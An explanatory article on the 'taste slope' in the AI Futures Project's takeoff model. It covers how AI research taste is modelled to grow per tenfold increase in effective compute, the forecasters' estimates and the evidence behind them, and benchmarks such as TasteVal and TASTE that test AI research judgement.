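# How much research taste AI gains per tenfold increase in effective compute

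## What the parameter measures and how the model uses it

The taste slope is a parameter in a forecasting model of AI progress. It measures how much an AI's research taste improves with each tenfold increase, or order of magnitude (OOM), in effective compute. The improvement is measured in standard deviations (SDs) of research taste among human AI researchers. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. With a slope of 2, an AI with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor has research taste two SDs higher.

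The model comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants. The group wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and superintelligence follows within a year. It has published two models of the period between those two events, and only the second includes a taste slope.

Kokotajlo and Lifland laid out the first in *Takeoff Forecast* (April 2025). They defined a series of milestones from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, and guessed how many years human researchers would need for each step without AI help and with a fixed stock of hardware. They then ran a simulation in which growing help from AI shortened those years. For example, they gave a median of four human-only years for the step from a superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best human researcher, with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be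 that good. In the simulation, the speedup from AI rose from 5x at the first milestone to 2,000x at the last, and the whole progression took about a year.

The closest equivalent to a taste slope in that model was a returns parameter, r, the number of times the value of the AIs' labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived it from their other guesses. If automating the median researcher takes ten years of research and matching the best one takes five more, those five years add 0.6 of a doubling in cumulative effort and raise the value of the AIs' labour roughly fivefold, so r is about 4. They also assumed that researchers' skill is lognormally distributed, so multiplying skill by a fixed factor always raises it by the same number of SDs. This made r somewhat like the later taste slope, but measured against research effort instead of effective compute.

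The second model came in December 2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main milestones are these:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can replace an AI company's whole coding staff, using no more than 5% of the company's compute.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has the research taste of the top human researcher and can automate AI research fully.
- Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

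Takeoff is the period from AC to ASI. Coding is already solved when it starts, and further gains in coding help less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. But the company can still get more value from each experiment. This is why the modellers expect research taste to drive any intelligence explosion, and why they care so much about how fast taste improves.

### Good and bad experiments

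Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* explains that an experiment in this setting means training a new model from scratch and checking whether a tweak to the training process made the model better. Each experiment takes engineering time and a lot of computing, so researchers can run far fewer than they would like.

Suppose two teams have the same three ideas and a week on the same chips. The first team launches one large run that changes the optimiser, the data mix and the learning-rate schedule all at once. The result is slightly better than the baseline, but the team can't tell which changes helped or whether any did harm. The second team tries each change separately on a small model, stops two of the runs early in the week because their curves show no improvement, and spends the remaining time scaling up the third. Both teams have used the same amount of compute, but only the second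 has an improvement it can put into the next big model.

*Pseudocode for the model* outlines an earlier attempt by Lifland to quantify research taste, in a simulation he coded in early 2024. A company has 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own design time, coding time, running time and expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. A team with taste T draws T of them at random and runs the one with the best gain for the time it takes, so a team with a taste of 1 simply runs a random experiment.

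The December model still treats taste as a multiplier on the value of each experiment, though it has no pool of experiments. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models, similarly assumes that better taste gets more out of the same compute. It also divides taste into a strategic part and a tactical part, which covers designing experiments and interpreting their results. The AI Futures model uses a single number for both parts.

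### The model step by step

The equations here follow a summary that a commenter posted under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum copy of the December post. The commenter wrote it after talking with two of the modellers for about an hour.

Human researchers come first. Their taste is lognormal, the median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.09 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7. That last number is the top-to-median taste ratio, M: how many times more value a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one. For someone z SDs above the median,

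taste = M^(z/3.09)

With M at 3.7, every SD multiplies taste by about 1.53.

AI goes on the same scale. Its position is a straight line in the logarithm of effective compute E, and the taste slope s is the steepness of the line:

z = s · log10(E) + constant

A separate parameter, the taste an AI has on the day it becomes an AC, sets the constant. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI reaches the median researcher's taste at about the time it has multiplied serial coding labour by ten.

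The model then calculates the company's mean research taste, assuming that AIs replace every human whose taste they exceed. The mean covers both the AIs and the remaining humans, so the slope has little effect while AI is a mediocre researcher and a much larger one once it is a good researcher. With M at 3.7, an all-human company averages 1.09. If each replaced researcher is counted at the AI's level, an AI one SD below the median researcher raises the average to only 1.11, and an AI at the median raises it to 1.23. Above the median, the AI sets the taste of most of the company and the average rises faster, to 1.59 when the AI is one SD above the median and 2.34 when it is two SDs above.

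The mean is a crude choice, and the commenter objected to it. The best few people in a laboratory set the direction for everybody else, so a mean probably understates their contribution. One of the modellers agreed that another way of combining people would be better and wrote that the team had run out of time to add one. The model also doesn't allow a human and an AI with different strengths to do better together than either would alone.

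Taste then meets experiment throughput, the rate at which the company runs experiments. Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, both with diminishing returns: a hundred times the coding labour counts as ten times, and ten times the compute counts as about four and a half. The two substitute poorly for each other, so no amount of coding makes up for a shortage of chips. The product of taste and throughput is research effort, which raises software efficiency S:

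research effort = taste × experiment throughput

rate of change of S = S^(1−β) × research effort

The exponent β represents how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. In the median case of the December post, β is about 0.315, so each time software efficiency doubles, the company needs about 24% more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Effective compute is training compute times S. More effective compute gives the AI better taste, and the loop starts again. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset β on its own, the result is a taste-only singularity, in which progress keeps accelerating with no added compute or coding labour.

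Several people have doubted that taste belongs in the loop the way the model includes it. One commenter argued that taste is a set of hunches about which experiments will be informative, that researchers acquire it only by running experiments or studying other people's, and that it becomes outdated as the field moves on. On this view, an AI's taste should depend on how many experiments it has learned from and how efficiently it learns, but in the model it depends only on effective compute. The objection seems fair, though effective compute could still be a decent proxy if both of those grow with it.

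Coding and taste may be two ends of one range of skill, from small tasks to large ones, rather than separate skills. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats them as one skill. Such a model is easier to follow and has fewer parameters to guess, but it has no room for a taste slope.

### From the slope to an exponent

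SDs are a convenient unit for comparing AIs with people. The loop, however, runs on the multiplier, so the slope needs converting. One OOM of effective compute moves the AI up by s SDs, and each SD multiplies taste by M^(1/3.09). One OOM therefore multiplies taste by

M^(s/3.09)

Taste is thus proportional to effective compute raised to some power m, and since ten to the power m has to equal the expression above,

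m = s · log10(M) / 3.09

Lifland's median slope was 2.1 until he raised it in August 2026. He based the 2.1 on how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures. With that slope and M at 3.7, log10(M) is 0.568 and m is about 0.39, so each OOM multiplies the AI's taste by about 2.4.

The slope alone also determines how much effective compute separates a median researcher from a top one, because they are always 3.09 SDs apart. M changes only how much that gap is worth.

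| Taste slope (SDs per OOM) | Exponent m, at M = 3.7 | Taste multiplier per OOM | OOMs from median to top researcher | The same as a multiple of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 2.6 | about 380x |
| 2.1 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 1.5 | about 30x |
| 3 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 1.0 | about 11x |

The slopes in the table don't look wildly different from one another, but the last column runs from elevenfold to nearly four-hundredfold.

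The differences keep growing past the top of the human range. The model's milestone there is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the top human is twice the top human's lead over the median researcher. This AI is 9.3 SDs above the median, with a taste of 3.7 cubed, or about 50. An AI starting at the median needs 7.7 OOMs to reach this milestone at a slope of 1.2 and 3.1 OOMs at a slope of 3.

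It is unclear whether "nine SDs above the median" describes anything real. No such researcher has ever lived, and the commenter who summarised the model did not know whether one would find research ideas fifty times better. A modeller replied that the full model includes limits on taste, which bend the curve down at high levels, and that the exponential is meant as an approximation around the human range. He had a little evidence for that range from a survey of twelve people. He used it to estimate the gain in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top, and compared this with the gain per SD between the median and the top. On a lognormal curve the ratio should be 1. It was 1.01 if the respondents were thinking of a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100. He advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt", which is reasonable given the small sample.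 The survey also provides no evidence about taste above the level of the top human.

### Per tenfold or per doubling

All of these numbers could be wrong, because the project's posts give values for the slope without a unit. The commenter's summary describes the slope as the gain per doubling of effective compute. There are about 3.3 doublings in an OOM, so on that reading a slope of 2.1 would mean 7 SDs per OOM, and an AI would go from median researcher to top researcher with less than a threefold increase in effective compute.

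The unit is unclear from the posts, so it has to be inferred from the model's outputs. A footnote to the December post calculates how the pace of progress changes in the median case if only taste improves. The calculation uses 0.315, which is β, and 0.248, which appears where m should be. A slope of 2.1 per OOM gives an m of 0.39, which is too high by a factor of about 1.6, while a slope of 2.1 per doubling gives 1.28, which is too high by a factor of more than 5.

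The per-doubling reading also conflicts with the modellers' own account of their results. An m of 1.28 would make the median case more explosive than the April 2025 model, but they report that it is less explosive, with each doubling of AI's research speedup taking 20% longer than the one before when only taste improves. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* does state the unit for a similar quantity, and roughly guesses about 1.2 SDs per OOM for human professions generally. The 7 SDs per OOM implied by the per-doubling reading would be far higher.

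The commenter may have written "per doubling" by mistake. A few lines earlier, the same summary correctly describes the exponent m as doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute, and the commenter could easily have repeated the phrase for this parameter.

Per OOM is therefore the better reading, but it doesn't fit perfectly. Working backwards from 0.248 with M at 3.7 gives a slope of 1.35 SDs per OOM, well below 2.1. The gap matters because a slope of 2.1 would give an m of 0.39, which would put the median case on the accelerating side of the line. The two figures would agree if the 2.1 covered about 1.6 OOMs. That would be true if the 2.1 were measured per year of AI progress and effective compute grew about fortyfold a year, but this is a guess.

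## Estimated values and the indirect evidence for them

Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, have published medians for the taste slope and the top-to-median taste ratio. Lifland raised both of his in August 2026, when Halstead published his first. The slopes below are in SDs per OOM, and the last two columns are calculated using the conversion in the previous section.

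| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top-to-median taste ratio | Taste multiplier per OOM | Effective compute from median to top researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 30x |
| Lifland, from August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 2.8 | 22x |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 3.6 | 14x |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 11x |

Small differences in the multiplier compound with each OOM, so after three OOMs an AI's taste is about 14 times better using Lifland's old medians and about 57 times better using Kokotajlo's.

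A forthcoming evaluation of AI research taste by P-Zero Research moved both Lifland and Halstead towards forecasting faster progress. Kokotajlo did not change his numbers because his slope was already the highest of the three. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had made "minor changes" to his takeoff parameters in the spring, which made his forecast slightly faster. The project gave no values at the time, so his slope of 3 could date from then or from earlier.

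The forecasters tried not to look at the model's results while they picked parameters, but conceded that they may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. That is hard to rule out because there is so little data to check the numbers against. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post says that only some of the parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The slope falls between the two, because it is based on real data, but about skills other than research taste.

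### Surveys behind the taste ratio

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland explained why the model uses two parameters here instead of one. The quantity that matters for takeoff is how much more value AI gets from each experiment after an OOM of progress, and he knew of no public research on that. But people at AI companies have some intuition about how much better the best researchers are than the median ones. He can ask them for that ratio, then separately estimate how fast AI moves through the range from median to best.

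One of the surveys predates the model. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked some friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25x, compared with the 4x that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. For research taste alone, without engineering skill, the median was 3.25x.

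The model should use the taste-only answer. The later medians of 3.7 and 4 are fairly close to it, and may be a little higher because they describe a rarer researcher. The best person in a company of 400 is about 2.8 SDs above the median. If that person's taste is 3.25 times the median researcher's, then taste at the 99.9th percentile is about 3.7 times the median researcher's, though the match with the later medians could be a coincidence.

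Using 6.25 by mistake would raise the exponent m, which links taste to effective compute, by more than half.

The sample is only eight friends, who had to imagine a company that has never existed. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cited their conversations with researchers and differences in researchers' pay. Pay is weak evidence for any particular ratio, because companies pay for more than taste and bid against one another for the same few people.

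The number of SDs an AI gains per OOM also depends on the population used to define an SD. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. Companies that hire so selectively probably have a narrower spread of ability than the field as a whole. An SD within such a company would then be a smaller step in skill, and an AI would gain more SDs per OOM. This makes it risky to apply a slope from, say, exam results in the general population to researchers at these companies.

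### How quickly AI has crossed the human range elsewhere

Lifland's slope comes from other skills, because research taste itself, he told AXRP, "essentially hasn't been studied at all" in public.

Taste might improve more slowly than skill at exams and games, because those have answers that a developer can check, so an AI can practise on them millions of times. Kokotajlo and Lifland proposed some training tasks for taste, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or naming the most promising breakthroughs of the six months after the AI's training data ends. They thought getting reliable answers to train on could be a serious obstacle, but noted that many coding tasks have the same problem.

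Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a worked estimate of the same kind, roughly 1.2 SDs per OOM, and gives it huge error bars.

Greenblatt's oldest comparison of language models is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. He took exams with known human score distributions, converted each model's percentile into SDs and subtracted GPT-3.5's result from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus. He thought GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so the average lead of 1.2 SDs implies roughly 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

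Greenblatt then looked at OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. On Codeforces programming contests and the AIME, an American math competition, each model was about one SD better than the one before. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thought a similar gap between o1-preview and o1 was plausible. That again gives about 1 SD per OOM. But this counts only reinforcement learning compute, which was still a minority of all training compute. Multiplying a small part of the total by ten raises the total by much less than an OOM, so the slope in the model's units could be steeper.

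The Go program AlphaGo Zero gives a higher number. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it improved from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counted this as 1.9 SDs for a little under three times the compute, or around 4 SDs per OOM. He lowered his estimate to between 2 and 4, partly because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. A larger version of the program needed more compute to reach the same levels. He also thought the figure might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search through possible moves while playing.

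The highest estimate comes from human brain size. People whose brains are one SD larger (about 12% by volume) have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which would add 6 SDs of IQ. Greenblatt gives a range of 2 to 6 SDs because it is unclear what brain size corresponds to in an AI. If it corresponds to model size, and training data has to grow in proportion, a tenfold larger brain is like a hundredfold increase in training compute, so the estimate falls to 3 SDs per tenfold increase. No human brain is close to ten times the normal size, so this is a very long extrapolation from a modest correlation. Greenblatt gave it little weight, although it pulled his estimate up somewhat.

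His 1.2 also measures something slightly different from the taste slope. He assumed that a company would use part of each OOM to run three times as many copies of the AI and make each one 1.25 times faster, and would gain 1.2 SDs of ability from the rest. A company that put everything into ability would gain more than 1.2 SDs per OOM, but it's hard to know how much more because he gave no rate for trading copies and speed for ability. On the other hand, he expected a constant number of SDs per OOM to overstate progress near the top of the human range, which is where the AI Futures model depends on the slope being right.

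Lifland knew Greenblatt's estimate because he commented on the draft. It is unclear how much he used it, and his own medians are nearly twice as high. Greenblatt put the normal pace of AI progress at about a fifteenfold increase in effective compute per year. At that pace, an AI would go from median to top researcher in about 26 months with Greenblatt's slope, 14 months with Lifland's current one, and 10 or 11 months with Kokotajlo's.

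All the language models in these comparisons are now several generations old. A newer analysis, from the end of August 2026, places AIs and nine tiers of human test-takers on common scales, using their benchmark scores. It has separate scales for different skills, and they disagree about how fast AI crosses the human range:

- On long practical tasks, the best AIs were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026. If the trend continues, they will pass a committee of domain experts by mid-2027.
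- On abstract puzzles, the trend reaches the level of a domain expert in spring 2027 and that of a top performer more than a year later.
- On scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 was already above all the human tiers, probably because these benchmarks mostly reward recall.

The tiers have no SDs attached, so we can't calculate a slope from them, although a climb from skilled generalist to expert committee in about a year seems similar to the AI Futures medians. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and four of the ten runs of the analysis put the human tiers in somewhat different places, which moves the dates by months or years. Which scale research taste most resembles is also a judgement call. Choosing what to try next seems closer to long practical tasks than to recall, but it isn't clearly close to any of the scales.

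### The April 2025 guess as a slope

The returns parameter r in the April 2025 model depended on two rough estimates, that going from median to top researcher would take five human-only years and that ten years of research had already been done. Kokotajlo and Lifland called the ten years a quick estimate. They got the five years by starting with another guess, that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take four years, and adding an allowance for reaching the median researcher's level somewhat before the superhuman coder. Their 80% interval ran from 1 to 25 years. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about human-only years.

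This guess can be converted to the later scale. Adding five years of research to a stock of ten is about 0.58 of a doubling in cumulative research effort. In the December model, with β at its median of 0.315 and a fixed stock of hardware, each doubling of effort yields about 3.2 doublings of software efficiency. The gap from the median to the top researcher therefore corresponds to about 1.9 doublings of software efficiency, or 0.56 of an OOM. That gap is 3.09 SDs, so the implied slope is about 5.5 SDs per OOM.

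| Human-only years from median to top researcher | Implied taste slope (SDs per OOM) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 24 |
| 5 | about 5.5 |
| 10 | about 3.2 |
| 25 | about 1.8 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland also worked through an alternative case of ten years, with an r of 2.3. This case implies a slope close to the 3 that Kokotajlo later chose. The full interval is so wide that it hardly constrains the slope. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch were more aggressive still. They guessed that the next step, from the top human level to a superintelligent AI researcher, would take 11.5 human-only years instead of 19, which implies a slope of nearly 8.

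The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post calls the old estimate of r crude and attributes most of the difference between the two models to how quickly AI improves at research taste. This also suggests that the slope roughly halved between April and December 2025 because the modellers replaced a guess about years with data from other domains. That seems like a better method, even if the data measure skills other than research taste.

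Tom Davidson, who published a compute-based model of takeoff in 2023, had a lower r from the start. His best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Davidson mainly measured how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, then doubled r to allow for abilities that the old algorithms didn't have. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that doubling r wasn't enough. They argued that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess engines, and that old algorithms might be just as incapable of reaching new levels. They may be right, but their argument is more about β than about the slope. If old algorithms need vast amounts of compute to match new ones, each year of research is worth more OOMs, but each OOM isn't necessarily worth more SDs.

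### Davidson's figure per tenfold

Davidson also estimated how much an OOM of effective compute speeds up research by making each AI researcher more capable. The median parameters of his model imply a factor of 4. As a check, he combined the survey of eight researchers with Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM and got a factor of only 1.5.

A commenter noticed that Davidson had used the wrong survey number, 2.5x. That is Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of the gain from replacing a real company's staff, who vary in ability, with copies of the best researcher. The right comparison for an improving AI is between a company of median researchers and a company of top ones, which is 6.25x. Davidson agreed and raised his figure to 2.2x per OOM.

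Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs are about 0.39 of the gap between a median and a top researcher. Raising the 6.25x ratio between them to the power 0.39 gives 2.0, close to Davidson's result. But the 6.25x includes engineering skill. With the taste-only ratio of 3.25x, the factor falls to about 1.6 per OOM, compared with 2.8 for Lifland's current medians and 3.8 for Kokotajlo's. Nearly all of that difference comes from the slope, since the ratios are similar.

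Davidson thought the lower number might mean that he had given too much weight to gains in ability. But 2.2x, combined with his other assumptions, would make it better to run twice as many copies of an AI than to double its effective training compute, which seemed wrong to him. The commenter added that with reasonable error bars on the inputs, 4x would still fall inside a 90% interval. The check reuses the same eight answers and the same 1.2, so it adds no new evidence about taste. Still, anyone who trusts both of those inputs should expect taste to improve considerably more slowly than the AI Futures medians imply.

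### Past the best human

The evidence so far covers the human range of research taste, but takeoff continues well beyond it, to a superintelligent AI researcher with about fifty times the median taste. The survey of twelve people doesn't cover such levels, so the modellers' remaining answer to doubts about these numbers is the model's ceiling on taste.

The ceiling may make little difference at the level of the superintelligent AI researcher, which is only about 6 SDs above the top human researcher. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the best possible experiment selection is at least 1,000 times better than that of the top humans. With a taste ratio of 3.7, that is about 16 SDs above the top human researcher. If the later model's ceiling is anywhere near this guess, it barely bends the curve at 6 SDs.

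They set such a high ceiling because returns to skill don't seem to flatten near the top of the human range, and because it would be odd if the best living researcher happened to sit right at the limit. They also made an argument they called hand-wavy, that the unseen part of a distribution is probably about as long as the part already seen. They speculated that the best human from a thousand or a million Earths might have about ten times better taste than anyone alive.

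The lognormal curve gives a smaller number. If each Earth has two million researchers and the taste ratio is 3.7, the best researcher on a million Earths is only about 2.6 times better than the best on one. So AI could reach fifty times the median only if machine minds differ from human ones in ways that people don't differ from one another.

Go is some evidence that AIs can far exceed the human range. Greenblatt thinks that the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, although human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 SDs above the median. But a Go program only has to win, while a research AI has to keep finding more valuable experiments. Greenblatt thought it plausible that returns to better taste fall steeply just beyond the human range, even if there is no sign of this within it. Lifland's early simulation shows how this could happen.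 It has a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, and once a team reliably picks the best one, better taste has no further benefit.

There is also an argument that returns should increase. The most capable researcher in the world can find ideas that are easy for them but were nearly impossible for everyone before them, and each new AI that is smarter than all its predecessors would be in this position. Davidson found this interesting and suggested looking for the effect in humans by comparing the best researcher with the tenth best. Under the lognormal curve, the best researcher in a company of a thousand has only about 1.4 times the taste of the tenth best. If people who have worked with both estimated a much higher ratio, that would be some reason to think the model underestimates taste beyond the human range.

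## Direct tests of AI research judgement

Measuring the taste slope directly would require giving a test of research taste to several AI models at known levels of effective compute, and to enough human researchers to estimate the size of one human SD. The slope would be the models' improvement in human SDs divided by the number of OOMs of effective compute between them. Nobody has published such a measurement, but P-Zero Research has come fairly close.

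### TasteVal

Lifland and Halstead moved towards higher slopes because of preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with verifiable answers. Jaffe and Sherburn published the full evaluation, *TasteVal*, in October 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead supported its design, so it isn't fully independent of the forecasts it informs.

TasteVal measures experimental taste, or how well a researcher designs experiments and interprets the results on a problem someone else has chosen. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. P-Zero keeps the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but it released an unused example. In that example, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, with over a billion in Chinese and only 12 million in Zulu, and has to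 choose 500 million for training a small model. The score is that model's average error across the nine languages, weighted equally. A researcher with good taste would quickly find out how heavily to filter the German pages and how often to repeat the Zulu ones.

The AI under test describes each experiment to a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the numbers without interpreting them. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. P-Zero recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same limits and the same coding AI. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

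If the best expert needs 40 chip hours to reach a score and an AI needs 20, the AI has a compute multiplier of 2. This suits the AI Futures model well, because there too a researcher with twice the taste makes the same progress in half the time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. These are some of the results:

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the best expert |
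|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from task to task. But the errors are mostly correlated across models, so the trend is more reliable than any single score.

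The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since, while final scores doubled about every 15 months throughout. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by about 60% and the compute multiplier rose eightfold. This is probably because an expert's score improves slowly late in a run, so a slightly better result can be equal to many extra hours of chip time. The compute multiplier is still the better match for taste in the model, but some of its acceleration may come from this slowdown in experts' progress.

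### What TasteVal implies for the slope

The human sample is the weakest part of TasteVal. It averaged only three experts per task, and the baseline uses only the best of them, so TasteVal has no human SD. Converting its scores to SDs therefore requires an SD taken from the forecasters' own taste ratio. With a ratio of 4, Opus 5.5 is 1.9 SDs above the best expert and GPT-4 is nearly 8 SDs below. Probably no working researcher is that far below the best expert, so the conversion doesn't mean much for the older models.

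Effective compute is also missing. Jaffe and Sherburn used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead, a measure of general AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. The AI Futures model assumes that each OOM of effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points. Kokotajlo's parameters, with their slope of 3, imply that taste doubles about every 8 points. Scaling from there gives a slope for each of the trends on TasteVal, if his taste ratio of 4 is right:

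| Trend | ECI points per doubling of taste | Implied taste slope (SDs per OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal before GPT-5.2 | 15.7 | about 1.5 |
| TasteVal since GPT-5.2 | 4.6 (95% interval 3.1–8.8) | about 5.2 (2.7–7.7) |
| Kokotajlo's parameters | about 8 | 3 |

The earlier trend is close to Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, and the later one is close to the 5.5 implied by the April 2025 guess. The forecasters' current medians fall between the two. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that the later trend would raise the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% under Kokotajlo's parameters, but they call this a naive extrapolation. The later trend covers less than a year, and the AI Futures model assumes that taste improves at a constant rate per OOM, whereas TasteVal found that the rate rose sharply.

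Taste also depends on how long a model thinks. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. It reached 2.11 when P-Zero made the model keep thinking while its experiments ran. None of this changes the model's training compute, so the same effective compute can produce different levels of taste. Some of the trend could come from newer models thinking for longer. There is also room to spend more on thinking, since an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

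Real research rarely comes with a clear score. When P-Zero hid the scoring on four of the tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant. If the pattern holds, AI reaches any given level of taste later on problems without a clear score, but the proportional gain per tenfold increase in effective compute is about the same, because both models lost roughly half of their multiplier.

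Models have improved more gradually at the related skill of predicting experimental results. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. P-Zero tested models on predicting the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise, and on the current trend they will have closed 90% of it in October 2030. This makes it harder to believe that experimental taste will keep doubling every three months, though a model can also get better at choosing experiments without predicting exact scores.

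### Choosing what to work on

Research taste in the AI Futures model includes choosing research directions, which TasteVal does not measure. To apply their result to the model, Jaffe and Sherburn had to assume that this skill improves as fast as experimental taste. Other tests give some reason to doubt that assumption.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, measures how often AI models agree with safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher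 agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most of the others did no better than guessing, including Opus 5, which had scored slightly above the best experts on TasteVal.

The human lead is less impressive than it looks. A commenter under the forum post on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the models had used few tokens and had no web search. Another commenter objected that only the humans could discuss their judgements. Before those discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements.

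Some of the models' errors also look easy to fix. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. It did much worse when both proposals answered the same prompt, apparently because it gave too much weight to how closely each one followed the prompt.

Estimating a slope from TASTE would be hard. The benchmark compares models with researchers' opinions rather than research results, and its human score is an average with no standard deviation. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and so many models score near chance that there is no trend to fit.

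*TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, instead of expert opinion. It counts each paper's citations over fixed periods, fits a line and ranks the papers by its slope. Models did poorly at predicting this ranking, and the forum copy of the paper is titled *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*. A commenter there asked whether a human researcher could get a high score. Without human scores, the poor results could just mean that citations are hard for anyone to predict. Citations also depend on fame and fashion, and unpublished work gets none, so they may be a poor guide to which experiments are useful inside an AI company.

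The evidence from other fields is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found nearly the reverse. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of the models' proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions fairly well but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, a good proposal can differ from everything that researchers published, so this comparison may measure similarity to humans more than taste.

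### Training models to judge research

AI companies could also train models for research judgement directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (Wen, Si, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built on a fine-tuned model, that predicts which of two research ideas will work better. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time. Teams of five experts, who together spent over 45 minutes on each prediction, were right 48.9%.

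In March 2026, two groups reported that fine-tuned models judged research better than larger general ones. In one study, frontier models sorted research ideas into four tiers of quality and were right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Human evaluators did somewhat better but hardly agreed with one another. The researchers then fine-tuned four base models on how institutions had sorted earlier research, since years of review and consensus are more reliable than any one reviewer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations instead. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) addressed the narrower question of which of two ideas will do better on a particular benchmark.

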